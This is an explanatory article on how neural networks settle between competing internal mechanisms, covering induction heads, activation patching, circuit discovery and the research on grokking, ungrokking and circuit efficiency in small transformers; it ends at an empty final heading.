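# How neural networks settle between competing mechanisms for the same task

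## What does it mean for a network to have two mechanisms for one task?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes those weights step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. The error depends only on the network's answers, not on how it computes them, so a network can learn more than one way to produce the same answer, and many do. A network that does arithmetic may store a table of sums from its training data as well as a procedure that works for any sum. A language model may store the fact that one word usually follows another, and may also be able to copy whatever followed that word earlier in the same text. Researchers call each of these methods, carried out by parts of the network working together, a *mechanism*.

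Researchers have studied which mechanism ends up producing the output in several kinds of cases. Some networks memorise their training data and much later switch to a general rule. A language model may be given a prompt that contradicts a fact it has stored, or may behave almost the same after an experimenter disables a part that had seemed essential. Most of the controlled evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, because the experimenter then knows the possible mechanisms in advance.

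### The transformer as a sum

Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

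Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of describing this computation that suits the study of mechanisms. At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as a numerical code for the token at that position. Every layer takes the vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Two types of component do the adding. An *attention head* moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one: it assigns a weight to each earlier position and brings over a transformed copy of the vectors there in proportion to those weights. An *MLP* (short for multi-layer perceptron) is the feed-forward part of a layer and processes each position separately. After the last layer, one matrix converts the finished vector into logits:

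logits = W × (token code + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs)

Multiplication by the matrix W distributes over the sum, so every component makes its own identifiable contribution to every logit. However, the sum holds only up to a scaling factor that varies with the input, because transformers rescale the vector at certain points, a step Elhage and colleagues set aside. Later components also take the outputs of earlier ones as part of their input, so a change early in the network can alter what later components add.

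Different terms of this sum can reach the same answer by different means. One term runs from the token code to the logits without passing through any layer. It can only represent which tokens tend to follow the current one, and Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack". An *induction head* can also produce "Obama" if "Barack Obama" has already appeared in the text. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The induction head then gives a high weight to any position whose record matches the current token, and raises the logit of the token at that position.

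*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, stored associations can't help, so the test isolates these two behaviours. The paper also claims that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, meaning the use of information in the prompt with no change to the weights. It supports this claim with strong causal evidence in small models without MLPs and with correlations in large models.

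The two heads and the connection between them form a *circuit*, which is the specific set of components and connections that implement a mechanism. The mechanism is the computation that the circuit performs.

### Which mechanism training builds, and which one runs

Which of two mechanisms "wins" can be a question about training or about a single input. During training, the question is which mechanism the weight updates create, strengthen or wear away. For a single input, it is which mechanism determines the output of a trained network that has both.

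A control experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the role of the input. The researchers trained ten small four-layer transformers on prompts that opened with one of two cue tokens. Under one cue, the right answer was the token that had followed the query token earlier in the prompt. Under the other, the answer was not in the prompt and came from a fixed token-to-token table that the model had to memorise. Seven of the ten models learned both rules to at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then used *ablation*, removing or overwriting a component's output to see what changed. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads in three of the layers damaged copying but spared recall from the table, while ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. These six models had therefore learned both mechanisms, and the cue token determined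 which one supplied the answer.

The same networks show that what a model can do may differ from what it tends to do. Someone who tested them only on prompts with the table cue would see no copying and might conclude that they could not copy, yet they copy almost perfectly after a change of one token. So if further training makes a behaviour disappear, the mechanism behind it may be gone, or it may be intact but no longer determine the output on the inputs people try. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) observed a case of this kind during training in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, their two-layer transformer contained two strategies, and control of the output shifted from one to the other.

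### Inputs on which the mechanisms disagree

If two mechanisms give the same answer on every training example, accuracy on those examples cannot show which one a network relies on, or whether it blends them. New test examples from the same source do not help. Singh and colleagues built training data on which two mechanisms always agree. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters with their labels and then a third image to label. One of the two labelled images always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore answer correctly either by looking the label up in the prompt or by recalling it from its weights.

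A *conflict input* is one on which the two mechanisms would give different answers, so the output shows which one prevailed. Suppose a story introduces a man named Barack Ferreira and reaches "Barack" again some paragraphs later. The stored association favours "Obama" and the induction head favours "Ferreira". In the character task, swapping the two labels in the prompt also creates a conflict. In their scoring, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the logit of the right answer with the logit of the answer the other rule would have given, so they could tell when a mistake came from that rule.

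An example with invented numbers shows what a conflict input measures. Suppose the stored association adds 3 to the logit of "Obama", the induction head adds 4 to the logit of whichever token followed "Barack" earlier in the prompt, and no other tokens matter. Further training or a different passage earlier in the prompt might then reduce the induction head's contribution to 70% of its former size, from 4 to 2.8.

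| Prompt | Induction head adds | Logit of "Obama" | Logit of "Ferreira" | Probability of "Obama" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (earlier "Barack Ferreira") | 4 | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| Conflict | 2.8 | 3 | 2.8 | 55% |
| Agreement (earlier "Barack Obama") | 4 | 7 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Agreement | 2.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 99.7% |

On the conflict prompt, the model's top answer flips from "Ferreira" to "Obama" when the induction head's contribution falls below 3, or 75% of its original size. A smooth change inside the network can therefore look abrupt from outside. Both mechanisms are still present after the flip, and the induction head has kept most of its strength. On the agreement prompt, the same change barely affects the output. Even with the induction head removed entirely, "Obama" would keep a probability of 95%.

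Conflict inputs have a weakness too, because they are by design unlike the training data. They show which mechanism prevails when the two disagree, but that mechanism may not be the one that produces the answer when they agree. In the lower half of the table, no single mechanism wins, since both add to the same logit. An answer of "Ferreira" also does not prove that an induction head produced it, because a third mechanism could favour the same word.

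### Looking inside

Ablation addresses that last doubt because it links an answer to particular components, but the result depends on what the experimenter substitutes for their original output: zeros, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested twelve neurons (single units of the MLPs) in Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the twelve to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the twelve neurons' values with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular country, although the zeroing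 result alone could have suggested that they did.

*Activation patching* is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's value with the saved one. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component handles information about the landmark, because only the landmark differs between the prompts.

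Copying values from a corrupted prompt into a normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while copying normal values into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If two mechanisms can each produce the answer alone, disabling either one does no harm, so a search for necessary components misses both, but a search for sufficient components finds them. Ablation misses them for the same reason, and it can further understate a component's importance when later components compensate for its loss.

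Researchers can also compare a network's outputs with those of each strategy. On a sufficiently simple task, they can calculate the exact probabilities each strategy would assign if followed perfectly, and measure which the network's outputs most resemble. This can separate strategies even when their top answers are the same, though networks with similar outputs may work differently inside. Another test swaps layers between checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. Singh and colleagues put the final version of the second layer into earlier checkpoints and found that, for those saved after an initial phase of training, the network behaved much as before, so the change of strategy lay in the first layer.

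### Two circuits need not be two mechanisms

Automated tools can now search a network for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task. There is good evidence that finding different circuits for different inputs does not necessarily mean the network uses different mechanisms for them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards for a valid circuit single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could run each sub-network on its own, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms,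 searched the network for places that matched them, and found 159 perfect matches across the two. As the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

The figure of 85 reflects how many overlapping subsets of the same few neurons can pass the test, rather than how many mechanisms the network runs. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains the high count. Méloux and colleagues grant that larger networks might not share the problem, but say this would have to be demonstrated.

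Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the problem in real language models, using five from the Pythia family, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and public training text. The task was pure copying. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, after which the model should output the target. The rule stayed the same across conditions, but the words came from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a control set that mixed the bands. The researchers extracted the circuits with ACDC, a program that goes through the connections between components and deletes each one whose ablation shifts the model's output by less than a set amount. Three extractions for each of the five conditions in each of the five models gave 75 circuits.

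Structurally, the circuits looked specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared more of their connections than two from different bands. The difference was small, at 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. Circuits from different bands differed most in the largest model, where they had only 37% of their combined connections in common.

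The functional tests gave evidence against specialisation. When the researchers took the connections shared by all five conditions and added those that ACDC had selected for one band alone, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance. In those same models, transplanting the internal vector from a run on one band into a run on another made the output follow the transplanted target at least 94% of the time. Even repeated extractions from a single band selected different connections. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three extractions, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other extractions' test data as on its own. A repeat of the experiment on subject–verb agreement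 also found circuits that differed in structure but functioned similarly, though rarer words no longer tended to yield bigger circuits.

A failure to find functional differences might only mean that the method was too blunt, so the study included the two-cue networks as a check. In those six models, the same procedure found that circuits for copying and for the memorised table overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated extractions under one cue, and that the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when an independent ablation has already confirmed them. It is still unclear whether it would detect them in a pretrained model, where nobody planted them. The study also pooled each connection over all positions in the text, so it could not have detected bands using the same connection at different positions.

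Yavuz's experiments in models of one to two billion parameters suggest one reason for the surplus of circuits. The models answered two-step riddles such as who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*, where the right answer is "Scar" and the intermediate step is "Simba". Copying the values of twelve selected neurons from a run on the question about the main character made the model prefer the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried every subset of the twelve. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce this change on their own. These subsets may not be separate mechanisms, because the effects of the neurons roughly added up. Disjoint subsets were also more common when the model had preferred the right answer by a narrow margin (13 of 15 cases) than by a wide one (4 of 13), though this comparison is exploratory because the cut-off between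 narrow and wide was chosen after a first look at the data. This pattern is expected if many neurons each contribute a little to one sum, since many different groups of them can then change the answer when the margin is small.

The opposite error is to mistake two mechanisms for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that standard methods can return a single circuit that merges two mechanisms and reproduces the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found for each task separately. It proposes grouping the examples by how the model seems to process them before searching for circuits. In that study, unlike the one on word frequency, circuits from different variants of a task often performed poorly on one another's examples, which is much better evidence of separate mechanisms than a difference in the diagrams. How different two circuits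 look also depends on the scale of the diagram. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of whole components consisted largely of the same MLPs whatever the task, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples of it.

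## Why does a network that has memorised its training data later switch to a general rule?

A network usually gets better on new examples at roughly the same time as on its training examples, and more training changes little once it has fitted the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an exception in *Grokking*. They trained small two-layer transformers to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where every result is a whole number from 0 to 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It trained on half the table and answered those entries almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all the entries right. The researchers named this late jump in test accuracy *grokking*.

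The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. One table listed the results of combining two reorderings of five objects. When the network was trained on 25% to 30% of its entries, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, while the time to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. When the network was trained on a large share of the table, training and test accuracy rose almost together. For a few operations, the network never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

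Power and colleagues also compared ways of helping the network generalise and found that *weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights, was the most effective. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the alternatives. However, they used no weight decay in the million-step division run, so weight decay can't fully explain grokking.

### Adding numbers on a circle

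Knowing what the network computes after the delay helps us find out what happens during it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out for addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It fitted those pairs early on, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

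Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. If each number is an angle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn brings the total back to 0. The network does this with several clocks that run at different speeds. For each speed, a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. To add a and b, the network goes through these steps:

1. The token codes represent a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b as cos(wb) and sin(wb).
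2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together to get the angle of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the last matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)). They add up the results for all the speeds, and the total is the logit of c.

When c is the right answer, the angle in step 3 is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its largest possible value. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In principle, one value would be enough to identify the right answer, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With all five values counted equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

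Two kinds of evidence support this reading of the weights. First, a sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Second, Nanda and colleagues ran a causal test by ablation. Removing everything from the logits except the five key frequencies reduced the loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%, while removing any one of the five raised it sharply.

The same ablations can track the general circuit during training, before it has any visible effect. The loss with only the key frequencies left in (restricted loss) falls as the general circuit improves. The loss on the training data with the key frequencies taken out (excluded loss) rises as the network comes to depend less on memorised answers. These two measures divided the run into three phases:

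| Epochs | What happened inside | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the key frequencies | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | The general circuit formed and gradually took over the training pairs | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorising circuit disappeared | Fell suddenly |

The general circuit was therefore largely in place before test accuracy jumped, but the memorising circuit probably masked its effect. The two circuits agree on training pairs. An unseen pair is a conflict input, because what the memorising circuit adds to the logits is unrelated to the correct sum. The answer is wrong as long as that contribution outweighs the general circuit's, so a gradual change in the balance between the circuits can flip many answers within a short time.

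The sum of the squared weights fell slowly while the general circuit formed and steeply while the memorising circuit disappeared. In this set-up, networks that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation did not grok.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed a theory of why weight decay would have this effect. With weight decay, training minimises

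loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

Cross-entropy is the average, over the training examples, of −log(probability of the right answer), and α sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Once the network answers every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number greater than 1 changes none of its answers but makes the right ones more probable, which lowers the cross-entropy. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which increase the penalty. Training therefore keeps changing the weights after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training examples, until the reduction in cross-entropy from larger logits balances the increase in the penalty.

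If a network contains two circuits that both get the training data right, either can produce the logits. *Circuit efficiency* is the size of the logit a circuit produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Strengthening an efficient circuit while weakening an inefficient one can lower the penalty on large weights without changing the logits on the training data. The loss can therefore keep falling as the network shifts from one circuit to the other, even though training accuracy stays the same.

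On this account, grokking needs three ingredients:

- The network can fit the training data with a circuit that generalises or with one that does not.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit is slower to learn.

Varma and colleagues checked that these ingredients are enough by simulating a model containing only them. They replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorising. Both give the right answer on training examples, but on test examples the general table is right and the memorising table is confidently wrong. The model multiplies each table's output by an adjustable strength and adds the results. Each strength is the product of two numbers that training adjusts separately. The update to each number is proportional to the other, so a table with a small starting value gains strength slowly. They started one of the general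 table's numbers at 0.005 and the matching number for the memorising table at 1. To make the general table more efficient, they gave it a norm of 1 at full strength and the memorising table a norm of 2.

The simulated loss curves looked like grokking. The memorising table gained strength first. The general table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced it, so test loss fell late, and the total norm fell too. When the researchers raised the general table's norm to 4, making it the less efficient one, it never grew and test loss stayed high. When they gave both tables the same starting values, test loss fell together with training loss. The researchers built these conditions into the simulation, so it shows that they are sufficient to produce such curves, but not that real networks meet them.

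The theory also predicts the final balance between two such circuits, which depends on how quickly a circuit's output grows with its weights. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2 to the power κ. The lowest loss comes from giving all the strength to the more efficient circuit if κ is 2 or more, and from a mixture if κ is below 2, with strengths proportional to the circuits' norms raised to the power −2κ/(2−κ). The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes that power −3, so the general table, with half the norm, should end up 2³ = 8 times as strong as the memorising one. The theory does not determine which case applies to a real transformer, so it does not rule out networks that keep both solutions permanently.

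### Why memorising costs more as the data grow

Varma and colleagues argue that the relative efficiency of the generalising and memorising circuits depends on the amount of training data. If we add an example to the training set, a circuit that computes the rule already produces the right answer, so its weights can stay as they are. A circuit that stores answers has to store another one, and unless it happens to get the new example right already, it needs larger weights to reach the same logits as before. The efficiency of memorising should therefore fall as the training set grows, while the efficiency of the general rule stays constant.

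To test this, they trained networks that contained only one of the circuits. To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on completely random labels. To get networks with only the general circuit, they trained on large datasets and kept those in which more than 95% of the logits, by norm, had the cosine form that Nanda and colleagues had found. The memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to reach a given logit when they had more training data, while the norm the generalising networks needed did not depend on the amount of data. Efficiency varied considerably between random starting points, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

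If memorising is cheaper on very small datasets and more expensive on large ones, the two costs must be equal somewhere in between. The researchers call this point the *critical dataset size*. They give no formula for it, but invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that, to reach a certain logit, a memorising circuit needs a sum of squared weights equal to the number of training examples, while the general circuit needs 1,000 whatever the number of examples. The penalty is α/2 times these amounts:

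| Training examples | Memorising, α = 0.001 | General, α = 0.001 | Memorising, α = 0.002 | General, α = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The critical dataset size here is 1,000 examples. With 400 examples, the memorising circuit has the lower penalty, so a network should never grok, however long it trains. Doubling α doubles every penalty but leaves the critical size at 1,000. Stronger weight decay may therefore make grokking happen sooner, but it should not change the amount of data needed for grokking.

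### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues used the critical dataset size to predict a behaviour that nobody had reported, which they call *ungrokking*. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, so the network should lose the general rule. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses an old skill as it learns from new data, except that in ungrokking the network trains on a smaller set of the old data.

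Researchers trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs of the addition task, then continued training them on only a subset. With small subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 0 while training accuracy stayed at 100%, a change called ungrokking. Final test accuracy dropped sharply within a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves of accuracy against subset size were almost identical for different strengths of weight decay. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine more tasks from modular arithmetic and the reordering of objects. Networks ungrokked on these too, and on most of them the drop came at the same subset size regardless of weight decay.

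This is the best evidence for the efficiency account. If grokking happened only because the general rule takes a long time to find, a network that had already found it should not go back to memorising. The theory also predicted beforehand that the strength of weight decay would not affect where the drop came.

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. According to the theory, the network can then end up with either circuit or a mixture of both. With a mixture, test accuracy should rise late but stop partway, which is called *semi-grokking*. To look for it, the researchers trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six ended in this state, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Many more stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 training pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs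 and then rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit. Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, because its absence would not have contradicted the theory.

The experiments also showed that the critical size depends on more than the task. Networks that had already grokked kept a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 training pairs, while a network starting from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. Their theory does not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn, or why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

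### A few neurons take over

The efficiency account leaves largely open where in the network the two circuits are. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for them in a simpler network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each input was a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn which three from 1,000 examples. At regular points in training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions changed, then counted the neurons that remained.

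While the network was failing on test examples, its predictions depended on a large share of its neurons. At the moment of grokking, that number fell to six in three of the five runs and to eight in the other two. Until shortly before then, the weights of these few neurons were about the same size as those of the others. Their weights then grew rapidly, while those of the other neurons slowly shrank. The total weight norm can therefore fall during grokking even as weights in a small part of the network grow strongly. These results fit the efficiency account and also show that the two solutions occupy largely separate neurons. However, Merrill and colleagues trained all their networks with weight decay. They also did not intervene on the growth of the weights, so their belief that this growth causes the switch is based on its timing.

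The early solution can be more than a list of memorised answers. In a transformer learning modular addition, test accuracy before grokking was well above chance. It matched the share of test pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling the training pair, for example answering 8 + 3 from a stored 3 + 8. For division, where the order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

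### Grokking without weight decay

Several explanations do not involve comparing two circuits. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights (the weight norm). Training loss is low for any weight norm above a certain level, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit the training data straight away, but generalises only after its weights have shrunk into that range. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it on arithmetic tasks. Their account explains why grokking can appear on ordinary data, where networks normally generalise without delay, but it too requires the weights to shrink.

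Another explanation is *lazy training*, in which a network fits the data through very small changes to its weights, so its internal features stay close to the random ones it started with. These features may be good enough for memorising but not for generalising, in which case test accuracy improves only once the network starts to learn new features. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) surveys work by Kumar and colleagues showing that the scale of a network's output, the fit between its initial features and the task, and the amount of data can all delay the learning of new features. Lyu and colleagues prove that some models grok when they start with large weights and are trained with weak weight decay.

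This account can explain grokking without regularisation, at least in shallow networks trained with squared-error loss. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, object that it does not explain why these particular tasks should lead to lazy training, or why deeper networks and networks trained with cross-entropy so often need weight decay to get out of it. Their own explanation begins with rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

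As in the efficiency account, a network that answers every training example correctly can lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its logits. Prieto and colleagues found that after this point the weight updates lie largely in the direction that scales them up. Without weight decay, nothing keeps the logits small. Softmax adds up their exponentials, and in the usual 32-bit format, adding a number below about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. The term for a wrong answer therefore vanishes from the sum once its logit is roughly 16 points below that of the right answer. When the terms for all the wrong answers have vanished, the computed loss is exactly zero and the example no longer pushes the right answer's logit up. They call this *softmax collapse*. If it affects enough examples before the general rule has formed, learning stops and the network never groks.

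They tested this explanation by changing how the softmax was computed. Their main network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Using 64-bit numbers in the softmax delayed collapse and raised test accuracy, while using 16-bit numbers brought collapse earlier and lowered test accuracy. They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive logits, which keeps the terms in the sum closer in size. With this change, networks that had been stuck at chance on the test data grokked modular addition and two other tasks. Their weight norm rose substantially as they did so, which shows that grokking does not require a falling weight norm.

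The researchers also removed the part of each training update that only scales up the logits, and the network then generalised without the long delay. This suggests that the delay arises at least partly because most of each update only makes the network more confident in answers it already has.

Unlike the other accounts, numerical stability explains why networks without weight decay so often fail to grok, and why they succeed with enough data. With more data, memorising is harder and collapse comes later, so the general rule has time to form. The account explains why learning can continue, but not why it should end in a general rule or why a grokked network returns to memorising when it loses some of its data.

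Varma and colleagues accept that their theory is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent, the step-by-step method of adjusting the weights, may also tend towards efficient circuits, though more weakly, adding to the effect of weight decay. If so, grokking should be slower without weight decay but still possible. The results on numerical stability are compatible with this idea but do not test it.

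Some cases of grokking may involve no competing circuits. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports the same delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new values from their similarity to known ones. A late rise in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that one circuit has replaced another.

### Can learning speeds predict which models grok?

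In the simulation with two lookup tables, the delay vanished when both were equally quick to learn. Song and Ye asked whether the speeds of memorising and generalising could predict how large a transformer must be to grok. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of each division table modulo ten primes between 97 and 139, with ten random starting points for every size.

A model large enough to store its training data does not always grok. Song and Ye estimated from tests on random labels that their models store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For the prime 113, the 6,328 training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, which would fill a model of about 55,000 parameters. Models well above the size needed for storage still generalised with no delay.

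The delay before generalising, known as grokking, may arise because larger networks can memorise faster than they can generalise. For each model size, the researchers measured how many epochs it took to fit the same number of random labels (the memorising time) and how many it took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions (the generalising time). Small models generalised faster than they memorised. As the models got larger, memorising time fell more steeply, until it was shorter than generalising time. For each prime, this crossover happened close to the smallest model size at which all ten runs showed a delay. The two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988 across the ten primes, and the crossover predicted the onset of grokking better than storage capacity did. The predicted size was consistently too high, however, with grokking typically beginning in models about 32% smaller.

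Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. The delay is the time between fitting the training data and reaching 98% test accuracy, so it is calculated partly from something very close to the generalising time. The empirical finding is that the time a model takes to fit random labels can substitute for the time it takes to fit the actual training data.

As a harder test, Song and Ye extrapolated from formulas fitted to each of the two times, with the prime and the number of parameters as inputs. For small primes, the formulas cross at two model sizes, and models between those sizes should grok. For 113, the crossings are at roughly 240,000 and 5 million parameters. Larger primes make the tables bigger and memorising slower, so this range narrows. It should disappear at a prime of about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193), above which no model of any size should grok consistently.

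The measurements agreed with the trend but not with the exact limit. Beyond that limit, five combinations of prime and model size still showed a delay in all ten runs. These were at the primes 173, 181 and 191, which all fall within the uncertainty range. At 193, 197 and 199, no tested model size showed a delay in all ten runs. The link between the crossing point and the onset of grokking also held when the researchers changed the weight decay, the learning rate or the share of the table used for training, but the size of the error changed, so each set-up needs its own calibration. Tests with different numbers of layers and different initial weight sizes were inconclusive.

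This test concerns speed, not efficiency. A model beyond the predicted limit learns the general rule before it has had time to memorise, so it generalises without a delay.

### Grokking with too little data

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report grokking below the critical dataset size, which seems to contradict the efficiency account. They trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the pairs for addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it as a teacher for a second transformer learning addition modulo 107. The second network learned partly from the right answers and partly by imitating the teacher's output probabilities, a method called distillation. With 20% of the pairs, it had not generalised after 30,000 training steps without the teacher, but it generalised quickly with the teacher, even without weight decay, and its weight norm rose as it did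 so.

Their critical size measures something different from the one in the efficiency account. They put it at about 25% of the pairs, because networks with that much data or less did not generalise during the training they received. Varma and colleagues put the point of equal efficiency below 1,500 of 12,769 pairs, or about 12%. At 20%, the general circuit should therefore already be more efficient, and the network should only need more time to learn it. Distillation seems to have helped the network reach that circuit faster. The rising weight norm is further evidence that grokking does not require smaller weights, although Prieto and colleagues had already shown this using the same replacement for softmax.

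### Do grokked circuits work on new facts?

The table for modular addition is fixed, so it cannot be used to test whether a grokked circuit would handle facts that the network learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions that combine two facts. For example, to say when Barack's wife was born, a model must first identify Michelle and then recall her year of birth. The transformers in the study reused the same weights in successive layers, so a fact stored in those weights was available for both steps. These transformers learned 40,000 invented facts, along with questions that combined pairs of them. The researchers kept 5% of the facts out of all the combined questions, so the transformers learned those facts only individually.

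The network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, its middle layers began to contain the linking entity (Michelle, in the example) for questions about the held-back facts as well. Its answers to these questions became reliably correct only after a million steps. The network had been using the same two-step route for ordinary facts since early in training. He and colleagues therefore describe grokking on this task as gradually connecting more facts to an existing route. When they added training questions that used the held-back facts in both the first and the second step, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 training steps.

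When they added such questions for the second step only, the accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the linking entity did not appear in the middle layers. So two networks can show the same late jump in accuracy but compute their answers differently. The researchers tried only a few mixtures of training data, so they do not know how common this is. Their results also may not apply to ordinary transformers, which have separate weights in each layer and have difficulty combining facts in this way.

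Finally, they taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. A network with the two-step circuit could often use a new fact immediately in the first step. When the second step needed the new fact, the network usually found the linking entity but gave the wrong answer. It could use new facts in the second step only after another long period of training or with many more examples that combined them. Networks that had grokked without the circuit memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with the old ones.

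## Can memorised answers and a general rule stay in one network?

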